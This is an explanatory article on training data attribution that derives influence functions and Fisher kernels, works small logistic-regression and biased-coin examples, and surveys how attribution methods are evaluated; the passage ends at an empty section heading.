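# Fisher kernels and influence functions for attributing predictions to training examples

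## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to training examples, and how do influence functions do it?

A training data attribution method takes a trained model and one of its outputs, called the query, and scores every training example by its importance to that output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the task this way. Engineers use the scores to explain odd predictions, to find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data, and to decide which data to keep.

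Influence functions and Fisher kernels are two attribution scores with nearly the same formula. An influence function estimates how the model's error on the query would change if a training example were missing. A Fisher kernel measures how similar two examples are under the trained model. Both multiply a gradient for the query by a gradient for the training example, with the inverse of a matrix in between. The influence function uses the Hessian, which records the curvature of the training loss, while the Fisher kernel uses the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. Influence functions are the older tool for attribution. Statisticians used them to study outliers in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

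### Removal and resemblance

Attributing a model's output to a training example can mean that the example caused the output, in the sense that the output would have been different without it. It can also mean that the example resembles the query, in the sense that the model represents the two in much the same way.

The training examples that most resemble a query can easily differ from those that most affect the model's answer. Suppose a thousand web pages state, in almost the same words, that Carleton College is in the United States. Each page closely resembles a query about where the college is, but deleting any one of them would not change the model's answer. A page that never mentions Carleton might still shift the answer a little by making "USA" a more likely completion for questions about colleges in general.

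Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found this split in an 8-billion-parameter language model. BM25, a keyword-matching method that does not use the model, was better at finding passages that state a fact. Their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raise the model's probability of the right answer. Many of those passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced common names or the type of answer the question calls for. The gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

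*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods over 5 tasks and 7 fine-tuned language models. Methods agreed moderately on how to rank the training data when they used the same source of information, such as gradients or internal activations. Agreement was low between methods that used different sources, and it varied by task.

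Some developers use similarity instead of influence because it takes less compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose representations are closest to an output's, and describes the result as a proxy for influence, since inverting a Hessian is intractable at that scale. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats similarity methods as peripheral to the field because many of them ignore the model's behaviour. That objection does not apply to the Fisher kernel, which is a similarity score but takes its features from the model's own gradients, as an influence function does.

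### A model small enough to see through

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, shows every quantity that the scores need. Think of a spam filter. An email is a vector $x$ of numbers, such as word counts, with a label $y$ that is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ otherwise; write $z=(x,y)$ for the pair. The model has a vector of parameters $\theta$, one weight per word, and gives label $y$ the probability

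$$p(y\mid x)=\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss on an example is its negative log-likelihood, $L(z,\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x)$. It is close to zero when the model gives the true label a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. We train the model by searching for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $J(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$.

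The *per-example gradient* $g(z)$ is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to all the parameters, taken at $\hat\theta$. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. In logistic regression it works out as

$$g(z)=-\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)\;y\,x.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. So the gradient is near zero for an email that the model confidently classifies correctly, and large for one it gets badly wrong.

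The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$. It measures curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. A small step away from $\hat\theta$ raises the training loss more in a direction of high curvature than in one of low curvature, so the data constrain the parameters more tightly in high-curvature directions.

An inner product, or dot product, multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A *kernel* is a function of two examples that equals the inner product of feature vectors computed from each, so it measures their similarity. The gradient dot product $g(q)^\top g(z)$, for a query $q$ and a training example $z$, is a kernel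 with gradients as its features.

The calculation is easy to check by hand if each email has only a single constant feature, $x=1$, so that the model can learn only the overall share of spam. If eight of ten training emails are spam, the trained model predicts a spam probability of 0.8. The gradient is then $-0.2$ for a spam email and $+0.8$ for a non-spam email, and the Hessian is the single number $0.8\times0.2=0.16$.

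### Deriving the influence score

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a query is to delete the example, retrain the model, and compute the query's loss again. The change in loss is the *leave-one-out effect*. Measuring it requires a separate retraining for each training example, which influence functions are designed to avoid. The derivation below follows the order in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) and uses Koh and Liang's weighting.

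Instead of deleting $z$ outright, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the best parameters depend on that weight:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the original model. Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels $z$ and amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

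$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The left-hand term contributes the Hessian times the rate at which the parameters move, and the other term leaves the gradient of $z$:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+g(z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g(z).$$

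That is how the parameters respond to extra weight on $z$. The chain rule carries the response over to the query's loss, whose derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $-g(q)^\top H^{-1}g(z)$. Multiplying by $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the predicted effect of removal:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,g(q)^\top H^{-1}g(z),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z$.

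The influence score is $g(q)^\top H^{-1}g(z)$. A positive score means that removing $z$ should raise the loss on the query, so $z$ was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. Sign conventions differ across papers. Koh and Liang report the derivative for adding weight to $z$, which is the negative of this score, so a positive value in their convention marks a harmful example (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change the ranking and matters only when comparing the predicted size of an effect with the outcome of retraining.

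In the ten-email model, with a new spam email as the query, the formula gives:

| Email removed | Gradient | Predicted change in the query's loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.2 | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| Not spam | +0.8 | −0.100 | −0.105 |

The formula gets the signs and the order right, but both predictions are slightly too small. The error is larger for the parameter itself. The formula predicts that removing a non-spam email will raise $\theta$ by 0.50, but refitting raises it by 0.69, because that email was half of the evidence against spam.

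### The work that the inverse Hessian does

Without $H^{-1}$, the influence score would be the plain gradient dot product. The matrix accounts for the other training examples. If the gradient of $z$ points in a direction where the training loss is nearly flat, changing the weight of $z$ moves the parameters a long way, because moving in that direction barely raises the loss. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) makes the same observation for models fitted by minimising a sum of losses, where the parameters can shift the most in the flattest directions.

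Koh and Liang tested how much this matters with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative. As a result, without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 counted as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s were harmful. When they dropped the other weighting, which is the probability of the wrong label, many training images with almost no true influence got inflated scores.

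Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, asked whether the gradient dot product and the influence score estimate the same quantity. The gradient dot product approximates the effect on the query of a single training step on $z$, while the influence score approximates the effect after the model reaches a new optimum. They computed the inverse-Hessian response and the exact one-step effects for a logistic regression on small images of clothing, where the optimum is unique and the usual complications of neural networks can't explain a disagreement. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Measuring the query by its raw output score instead of its loss also changed the ranking significantly. Two attribution methods may therefore disagree because they estimate different counterfactual effects, even if both approximate those effects well.

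Li and colleagues also show that plain feature similarity can be interpreted causally. If you freeze the features and take one step that raises the model's output on $z$ regardless of its label, the output on the query changes in proportion to the inner product of the feature vectors of $z$ and the query. This intervention is fairly artificial, since nobody trains models while ignoring the labels, but it means that similarity and influence are more closely related than they sound.

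The influence score itself shows the connection from the other side. When $H$ has an inverse with only positive eigenvalues, that inverse splits into two equal factors, and

$$g(q)^\top H^{-1}g(z)=\big(H^{-1/2}g(q)\big)^\top\big(H^{-1/2}g(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product of two rescaled gradients, so an influence score is a kernel. The score estimates a causal effect and also measures how similar the two gradients are.

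### Where the derivation breaks

The argument requires a twice-differentiable loss, parameters at a true minimum, a *positive-definite* Hessian (one whose eigenvalues are all positive, so it is invertible), and a change small enough for a linear approximation. Regularised logistic regression meets the first three conditions. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that neural networks usually do not, because their loss surfaces are often flat or curved downwards in some directions and training rarely runs to convergence.

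Smoothness is the easiest condition to restore. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has a kink, and Koh and Liang found that influence functions computed with it badly overestimated the effect of removing training examples. When they used a smoothed version of the loss instead, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining with the original loss.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the training gradient is zero. If training stops early, some gradient remains. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum this has a limited effect on how examples are ranked, because the remaining gradient adds the same shift to the parameters whichever example one reweights. However, it makes the comparison with retraining unreliable, because further training without $z$ moves the parameters partly because $z$ is gone and partly because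 the model is still learning from the other examples.

The Hessian $H$ of a large network is not positive definite, because a network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, joined by directions in which the loss does not change. Along those directions the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero, so it has no inverse. Away from a minimum it can also have negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy is *damping*, which means inverting $H+\lambda I$ instead of $H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. This amounts to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values. Deng and colleagues warn that $\lambda$ is hard to choose without a ground truth to tune against, and that too small a value can degrade the scores considerably.

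Having many minima causes another problem that damping cannot fix. Retraining from a new random start may end in a different minimum even if no example is removed, so the leave-one-out effect is noisy. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues show that influence scores track retraining well in logistic regression but poorly in multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. They argue that in the latter case the scores estimate a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's other predictions roughly the same.

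Deleting an example is a finite change, but the derivation estimates its effect from the slope at the starting point. The resulting error is often harmless for one example among thousands, but it matters more for groups. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that influence scores add up across a group because of this linear approximation, whereas the real effects of retraining need not. For example, if a training set contains two copies of a rare fact, removing either copy may change little while removing both may make the model lose the fact, and the sum of the two scores misses this difference.

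### From regression outliers to neural networks

The influence function comes from robust statistics, where most authors credit it to Hampel's 1974 work. Cook in 1977, and Cook and Weisberg in 1980 and 1982, developed related diagnostics for regression to address a practical problem. As Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, a single outlier can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the other points, and finding it by refitting the model once per observation took a lot of computation. The datasets were tiny by present standards. One of Cook and Weisberg's had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

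Koh and Liang extended the method to models with thousands of parameters and checked its predictions by retraining. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, they chose one misclassified test image and retrained the model after removing each of the image's 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then repeated the test with a small convolutional network that had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With damping of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

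This result did a lot to popularise influence functions for neural networks, but it is weaker than it looks. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and the correlation covers only the 100 most influential examples. Retraining also continued from the existing parameters rather than starting from scratch, which removes much of the randomness that makes the leave-one-out effect hard to predict.

Their applications are perhaps more persuasive. In one, they took 20,000 patient records for a hospital-readmission model and deleted 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set. The learned weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misclassified child, the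 four remaining children ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

Koh and Liang also compared influence with resemblance, using two classifiers trained on photographs of dogs and fish. In a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel, influence fell as pixel distance grew, and nearby fish mostly helped to classify a test fish while nearby dogs mostly hurt. In a classifier built on the Inception image network, influence had much less to do with pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images for a test fish were dogs. This can happen because, in the logistic-regression formula, a training image that has the opposite label and also points the opposite way in feature space gets a positive score. The two minus signs cancel, so the dog helps as a negative example.

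### How researchers judge an attribution

Attribution scores can measure different things, so they can be tested in different ways. The most literal test uses the leave-one-out effect, which is large and positive when the query's loss rises substantially if the model is trained without the example. Researchers rarely need the size of every predicted effect to be right, so they often compare orderings with a *rank correlation* such as Spearman's, which correlates positions in two lists instead of raw values. A high rank correlation shows that a method puts the examples in nearly the same order as the reference, whatever the scale of its scores.

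Removing one example from a large training set usually does very little, and training noise can swamp the effect. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the *linear datamodeling score*, which removes many examples at once. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, each holding the same fraction of it, trains a model on each, and records an output for the query, $f(q;\hat\theta(S_j))$. The attribution method predicts that output by adding up its scores $\tau(q,z)$ for the examples in the subset. The result is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two lists, averaged over queries:

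$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(q,z)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

With influence scores, $f$ should be a quantity that helpful examples increase, such as the log-probability of the query's label. A high value shows that the summed scores predict which training subsets produce models that do well on the query.

Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models were enough for a stable estimate, which is feasible for small networks but not for large language models. Two runs on the same subset can also differ by chance, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses the expected output over runs as the target and derives corrections for the remaining noise. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes that training examples can interact in quite different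 ways and still produce the same individual scores. The linear datamodeling score cannot distinguish these cases because it only uses the sum of those scores.

When retraining is impossible, researchers plant or label relevant examples in advance and check whether a method finds them. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. For factual queries, Chang and colleagues use *recall@10*, the share of queries for which the top ten results include a passage stating the fact, and *mean reciprocal rank*, the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first such passage. High recovery shows that a method finds examples independently marked as relevant, but not that those examples changed the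 model.

Recovery figures also depend heavily on the number of candidates searched. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 against 300 distractors per query but 0.001 against all 19.6 million candidate sentences. To measure influence without full retraining, they added a *tail-patch* test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measures the change in the probability of the answer. A large increase shows that training on the passage now makes the answer more likely, but not that it did so during the original training. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, includes both main kinds of test. It provides the linear datamodeling score for models small enough to retrain hundreds of times, and recovery of passages that entail a fact for larger models.

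## How does a Fisher kernel measure the similarity of two examples?

Fisher kernels come from the study of DNA and protein sequences, which are hard to compare because they differ in length. *Generative* models, which assign a probability to the whole object, handle this well. The one usually used for sequences is the hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as the output of a chain of unseen states. *Discriminative* methods such as support vector machines learn only the boundary between classes and often classify better. But they need a kernel to compare objects, and in the 1990s there was no systematic way to construct one for sequences. In 1998, Jaakkola and Haussler's *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* proposed deriving the kernel from a generative model.

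Start with a fitted model $p(X\mid\theta)$. For each object $X$, compute the gradient of its log-likelihood, known as the *Fisher score*:

$$u(X)=\nabla_\theta\log p(X\mid\theta).$$

It has one entry per parameter, so a short protein and a long one get vectors of the same length. The Fisher kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, weighted by the inverse of the *Fisher information matrix* $F$:

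$$K(X,X')=u(X)^\top F^{-1}u(X'),\qquad F=\mathbb E_{X\sim p(X\mid\theta)}\big[u(X)\,u(X)^\top\big].$$

The expectation is over samples from the model. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, then $g=-u$ and the two minus signs cancel, so the kernel equals the Fisher-kernel score $g(q)^\top F^{-1}g(z)$.

Jaakkola and Haussler tested the kernel on 9,350 DNA fragments, each 25 letters long, of which 2,029 contained a true splice site (a boundary between the expressed and unexpressed parts of a gene). They deliberately chose the poorest possible generative model, in which each of the four letters has probability 1/4 at every position. This model gives every fragment the same probability, so its probabilities cannot distinguish fragments with a true splice site from the rest. Its gradients still differ between fragments because they depend on which letter is at each position. A logistic regression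 on a squared version of the kernel, which also accounts for pairs of positions, made fewer errors than two much better generative models.

Their harder test was to recognise proteins from a family that was missing from the training data, using about 100 training sequences. The kernel classifier did substantially better than the hidden Markov model whose gradients it used. Jaakkola, Diekhans and Haussler (1999) developed this application further in *Using the Fisher kernel method to detect remote protein homologies*.

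### A biased coin

The smallest generative model is a coin with one parameter, the probability $p$ of heads. Let $p=0.1$. The log-likelihood of heads is $\log p$, with derivative $1/p=10$. The log-likelihood of tails is $\log(1-p)$, with derivative $-1/(1-p)=-1.11$. The Fisher information is the average squared derivative over tosses of this coin:

$$F=0.1\times10^2+0.9\times1.11^2=11.1.$$

Dividing each product of derivatives by 11.1 gives kernel values of 9 for two heads, 0.111 for two tails, and −1 for one head and one tail.

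We can also describe the same coin by its log-odds, $\eta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the form logistic regression uses. The derivatives are then $1-p=0.9$ for heads and $-p=-0.1$ for tails, and the Fisher information is $p(1-p)=0.09$.

| Pair of tosses | Dot product, using $p$ | Dot product, using log-odds | Fisher kernel, using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 100 | 0.81 | 9 |
| Tails, tails | 1.23 | 0.01 | 0.111 |
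| Heads, tails | −11.1 | −0.09 | −1 |

The dot products change with the description of the coin, but the kernel does not.

The kernel has no fixed maximum for identical objects, so two heads can be 81 times as similar as two tails even though the outcomes in each pair are identical. The *self-similarity* of an outcome, meaning its kernel value with itself, equals the odds against it here, so an outcome with probability 0.001 has a self-similarity of 999. Heads has a higher self-similarity than tails because it is rare, and seeing it changes the best value of the parameter much more than seeing tails, which barely changes it.

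In larger models too, rare or badly predicted examples tend to have large self-similarity. The kernel value of two different examples is the cosine of the angle between their rescaled gradients, multiplied by the lengths of both gradients. A training example with a very long rescaled gradient can therefore score highly for many queries that it only loosely resembles.

### What the inverse Fisher matrix does

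$F^{-1}$ puts all directions of the gradient on a common scale. Probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the average Fisher score over the model's own outputs is zero. $F$ is therefore the covariance matrix of the scores, as *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes. Multiplying each score by $F^{-1/2}$ *whitens* the scores, giving them variance one in every direction and no correlation between directions. VLFeat's *C API*, the documentation of a computer-vision library, describes this scaling as necessary for any meaningful comparison of the vectors.

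In the coin example, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{11.1}=3.33$. Dividing by it gives a rescaled score of 3 for heads and −0.333 for tails. Multiplying the rescaled scores of two flips gives their kernel value in the table. Without whitening, parameters with large gradients on almost every example would dominate the comparison, even though they do little to distinguish examples.

Another effect is that the kernel does not depend on how one writes the parameters. Suppose new parameters $\phi$ describe the same family of models, and let $J$ be the invertible matrix of derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $\phi$. By the chain rule the score becomes $J^\top u$, and the Fisher matrix becomes $J^\top FJ$. The kernel is then

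$$(J^\top u)^\top(J^\top FJ)^{-1}(J^\top u')=u^\top F^{-1}u'.$$

With only one parameter, the plain dot product also ranks pairs consistently, because changing how the parameter is described multiplies every value by the same number (0.0081 for the coin). With two or more parameters, such a change can alter the ranking. If a spam filter uses email length, and the unit changes from thousands of words to words, the gradient entry for the length weight grows a thousandfold and its contribution to the dot product grows a millionfold. Length then decides nearly every comparison, although the filter's predictions stay the same.

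The choice of $F$ is less arbitrary than it looks, because the way of measuring distance that it defines has a unique invariance property under natural transformations of probability distributions. *Item-to-item recommendation based on Contextual Fisher Information* (2016), which uses the kernel to compare products in a recommender system, cites a theorem of Čencov for this result.

The kernel also compares directions of improvement. An ordinary gradient points along the steepest ascent, but as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain, "steepest" depends on how one measures the length of a step. The ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the parameters. One can instead measure it by the change in the model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart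 two distributions are. For a small step $\delta$ this divergence is about $\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$, and the steepest direction becomes $F^{-1}u$, the *natural gradient*. If we take the inner product of two natural gradients and use $F$ to measure length, we get

$$(F^{-1}u)^\top F\,(F^{-1}u')=u^\top F^{-1}u',$$

which is the Fisher kernel again. Two examples are similar if the most efficient way of making one more probable is also an efficient way of making the other more probable.

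Perhaps the most intuitive interpretation of the Fisher kernel, which *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) takes from work by Seeger, involves shifting the fitted parameters at random. The shifts $\delta$ are small and have covariance matrix $F^{-1}$. Each shift changes the log-likelihood of an example by about $\delta^\top u$, and the covariance of these changes for two examples is $u^\top F^{-1}u'$. A high kernel value therefore means that the same shifts make both examples more probable or both less probable. The shifts have covariance $F^{-1}$ because the uncertainty that remains about a model's parameters after fitting is roughly proportional to $F^{-1}$, so they are largest where the data leave the parameters least certain.

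### From image patches to network gradients

Perronnin and Dance (2007) applied the method to images in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the technique. The method treats an image as a collection of small patches and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to patches from many images. It computes the gradient $u$ of each image's log-likelihood under this mixture, factors $F^{-1}$ as $L^\top L$, and stores the rescaled gradient $Lu$, called a *Fisher vector*. The dot product of two Fisher vectors equals the Fisher kernel, so a fast linear classifier can use them directly.

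The dominant method at the time assigned each patch to the nearest of a fixed set of prototypes and counted the patches assigned to each. Sánchez and colleagues show that this is the special case that uses only the gradients for the mixture weights. The other gradients describe how the patches differ from the prototypes, and including them improved accuracy considerably.

Patches that follow the general mixture contribute almost nothing to a Fisher vector, because their gradients average out to zero. The vector therefore mostly reflects the unusual part of the image, and it gets shorter as that part takes up less of the image. An image of a small dog in a large field would thus get a short vector. Sánchez and colleagues rescaled every Fisher vector to length one to remove this effect.

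Convolutional networks overtook Fisher vectors in the 2012 ImageNet competition. In *Deep Fishing*, Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015) then described an image by the gradient of a trained network's loss with respect to the weights of one layer. On the Pascal VOC 2007 benchmark, these gradients added a little useful information that the network's activations lacked. With AlexNet, the best gradient features gave a mean average precision of 80.9%, compared with 79.4% for the best activations of a single layer. With VGG16, a stronger network, the gain was smaller, from 89.4% to 90.0%.

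### When the likelihood is that of a label

An image classification network models only the probability of a label $y$ given an input image $x$, not the probability of $x$ itself. The kernel therefore compares gradients of $\log p(y\mid x)$ instead of $\log p(x)$.

Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, shows how. The model has one weight vector $w_c$ per class and computes a number $s_c=w_c^\top x$ for each. It turns these numbers into probabilities $p_c$ by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The loss is $-s_y+\log\sum_c e^{s_c}$. Its derivative with respect to $s_c$ is $p_c$ for a wrong class and $p_c-1$ for the true class. Write $r$ for the vector of these derivatives, called the *residual*. Since $s_c$ depends on the weights through $x$, the gradient for the whole weight matrix is

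$$g(z)=r\,x^\top,$$

the residual times the input. The dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

$$g(q)^\top g(z)=(r_q^\top r_z)\,(x_q^\top x_z).$$

The first factor measures the similarity of the model's errors on the two examples, and the second measures the similarity of their inputs. The labels affect the kernel through the errors.

Suppose the model gives two nearly identical photographs the same probabilities: 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fish. If both are labeled "cat", their residuals are $(-0.4,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and the dot product of the residuals is 0.26. If one is labeled "dog" instead, the dot product is −0.44, so the photographs count as opposites even though they look almost the same. If both are labeled "fish", which the model thinks unlikely, the dot product rises to 1.26. With $F^{-1}$ in between, the score no longer separates so cleanly into two factors,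 but it still depends on the labels through the residuals.

Gordo and colleagues found the same split in the fully connected layers of a deep network. There the gradient is the layer's input times a vector backpropagated from the layers above, so two images get a high kernel value only if both their inputs and their backpropagated vectors are similar. For a new image whose class is unknown, they used a uniform label, which gives every class the same weight. In attribution, the true label is better for investigating an error, and the model's predicted label is better for explaining the prediction.

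### Three matrices with one name

For a supervised model, the definition of $F$ doesn't specify where the inputs and labels in the expectation come from. Three choices are in use, and papers have called each of them "Fisher" or "empirical Fisher". The table follows the comparison by Kunstner and colleagues.

| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the full distribution of inputs | Drawn from the model | Fisher | (rarely used) |
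| The observed training inputs | Drawn from the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| The observed training inputs | The observed training labels | (no standard name) | Empirical Fisher |

The top row is closest to the matrix of Jaakkola and Haussler, whose models generate the entire object. A classifier does not model its inputs, so in practice one substitutes the training inputs. This gives the matrix in the middle row, which is the $F$ of the Fisher-kernel score:

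$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x_i)}\big[g(x_i,y)\,g(x_i,y)^\top\big].$$

The bottom row replaces the expectation with the label in the dataset:

$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i,y_i)\,g(x_i,y_i)^\top.$$

The training labels are not a sample from the model, so averaging over them may not estimate the true Fisher information. Suppose the coin model has $p=0.1$ but half of the actual tosses are heads. The true Fisher information is still 11.1, because it depends only on the model. The empirical version is 50.6, and collecting more tosses will not bring it closer. The two agree if the model matches the process that produced the data and there is enough data to fit it. Kunstner and colleagues argue that these conditions rarely hold in machine learning. High accuracy does not guarantee agreement. In one of their examples, a logistic regression with the wrong assumptions classified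 at least 85% of points correctly, but the two matrices differed greatly at the minimum.

In logistic regression, $F$ and the empirical matrix $\hat F$ differ only in how much weight they give each training input. If the model gives the true label of an email probability $\pi$, then $F$ weights that email by $\pi(1-\pi)$ and $\hat F$ weights it by $(1-\pi)^2$. An email with $\pi=0.1$, which the model gets badly wrong, has about 9 times the weight of one with $\pi=0.99$ in $F$, but 8,100 times the weight in $\hat F$. A few badly fitted examples can therefore dominate $\hat F$, and inverting it reduces the weight of the directions in which the model errs most.

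People usually defend $\hat F$ as convenient, because training code already computes gradients at the observed labels. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of $F$ with the same amount of computation.

It is less clear how much the way of computing $F$ matters in practice. The most direct comparison comes from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn. A popular method, elastic weight consolidation, uses the diagonal of $F$ to decide which weights to protect from change. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tested five ways of computing this diagonal on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact expectation over labels, 83.8% with one sampled label per input, and 83.3% with the observed labels, compared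 with 69.5% without any protection. The standard errors were around 0.7 points, so the ranking is only suggestive, but every version did far better than no protection. On an easier benchmark, all five did about equally well, although the best protection strength differed between them by orders of magnitude.

Van de Ven also found that papers rarely describe which version they use. The names are still unreliable, so only the formula reliably shows which matrix a paper means. For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula with the observed labels, calls it the "diagonal Fisher", and mentions the "empirical Fisher" as a separate alternative.

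### Leaving the matrix out

Practitioners often replace $F$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the plain gradient dot product. Jaakkola and Haussler did this for the protein models, which had several thousand parameters, and described the matrix as asymptotically "immaterial". They reasoned that in a logistic regression on these features, the matrix acts as a prior on the weights, and a prior matters less as data accumulate.

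This argument applies to a classifier trained on the gradients, which can learn how much weight to give each entry, so with enough data a poor initial scaling does little harm. Attribution has no such training step. The kernel value is the final score, so any distortion of scale directly affects the ranking. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied the kernel to attribution in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*. They call the version without $F$ the *practical* Fisher kernel. They report that dropping $F$ had a significant effect on their method's performance, and they kept the full kernel.

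Both practices are still used in work on language models. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two widely used methods that do not use a matrix. TracIn sums gradient dot products over several training checkpoints, and LESS uses the cosine between gradients so that examples with long gradients do not dominate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) covers methods that use an approximate inverse Fisher matrix, as well as Chang and colleagues' TrackStar, which whitens the gradients and then scales them to length one.

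### Distance and model similarity in two dimensions

Khanna and colleagues illustrate the Fisher kernel with 1,200 red and green points spread evenly over a square. They fit a logistic regression to the colours, pick one green point, and find the 40 points most similar to it and the 40 least similar under two kernels. The radial basis function kernel depends only on the distance between points, so it returns the nearest and farthest points, whatever their colour. The results from the fitted model's Fisher kernel depend on colour and on how well the model predicts each point.

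Writing $y$ for the colour as $+1$ or $-1$, and $\pi$ for the probability that the model gives to a point's true colour, the Fisher kernel here is

$$K(q,z)=y_q\,y_z\,(1-\pi_q)(1-\pi_z)\;x_q^\top F^{-1}x_z.$$

For points exactly on the decision boundary, the model gives each colour a probability of one half, so $1-\pi=0.5$ and the gradient is half as long as the input vector. Every input in this square has a length of at least $\sqrt2$, so the gradient has a length of at least 0.7. The formula therefore contradicts the experiment's caption, which states that the gradient and the similarity to all other points are zero on the boundary. As with the spam emails, the gradient approaches zero for points that the model confidently gets right. At $\pi=0.99$, the factor $1-\pi$ is 50 times smaller than on the boundary.

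The correction changes the ranking only through the factor $1-\pi_z$, which favours training points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The factor $1-\pi_q$ multiplies all of a query's scores equally, so it does not affect their order.

The experiment shows that similarity under a trained model can differ sharply from distance, but its comparison of the two kernels is rather uneven. The distance kernel has no access to the colours, so restricting it to points of the same colour would remove some of the difference. The effect of the residual would remain. A training point can be right next to the query, share its colour, and still score almost nothing because the model already predicts that point with near certainty.

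## When do the two scores agree, and when do they differ?

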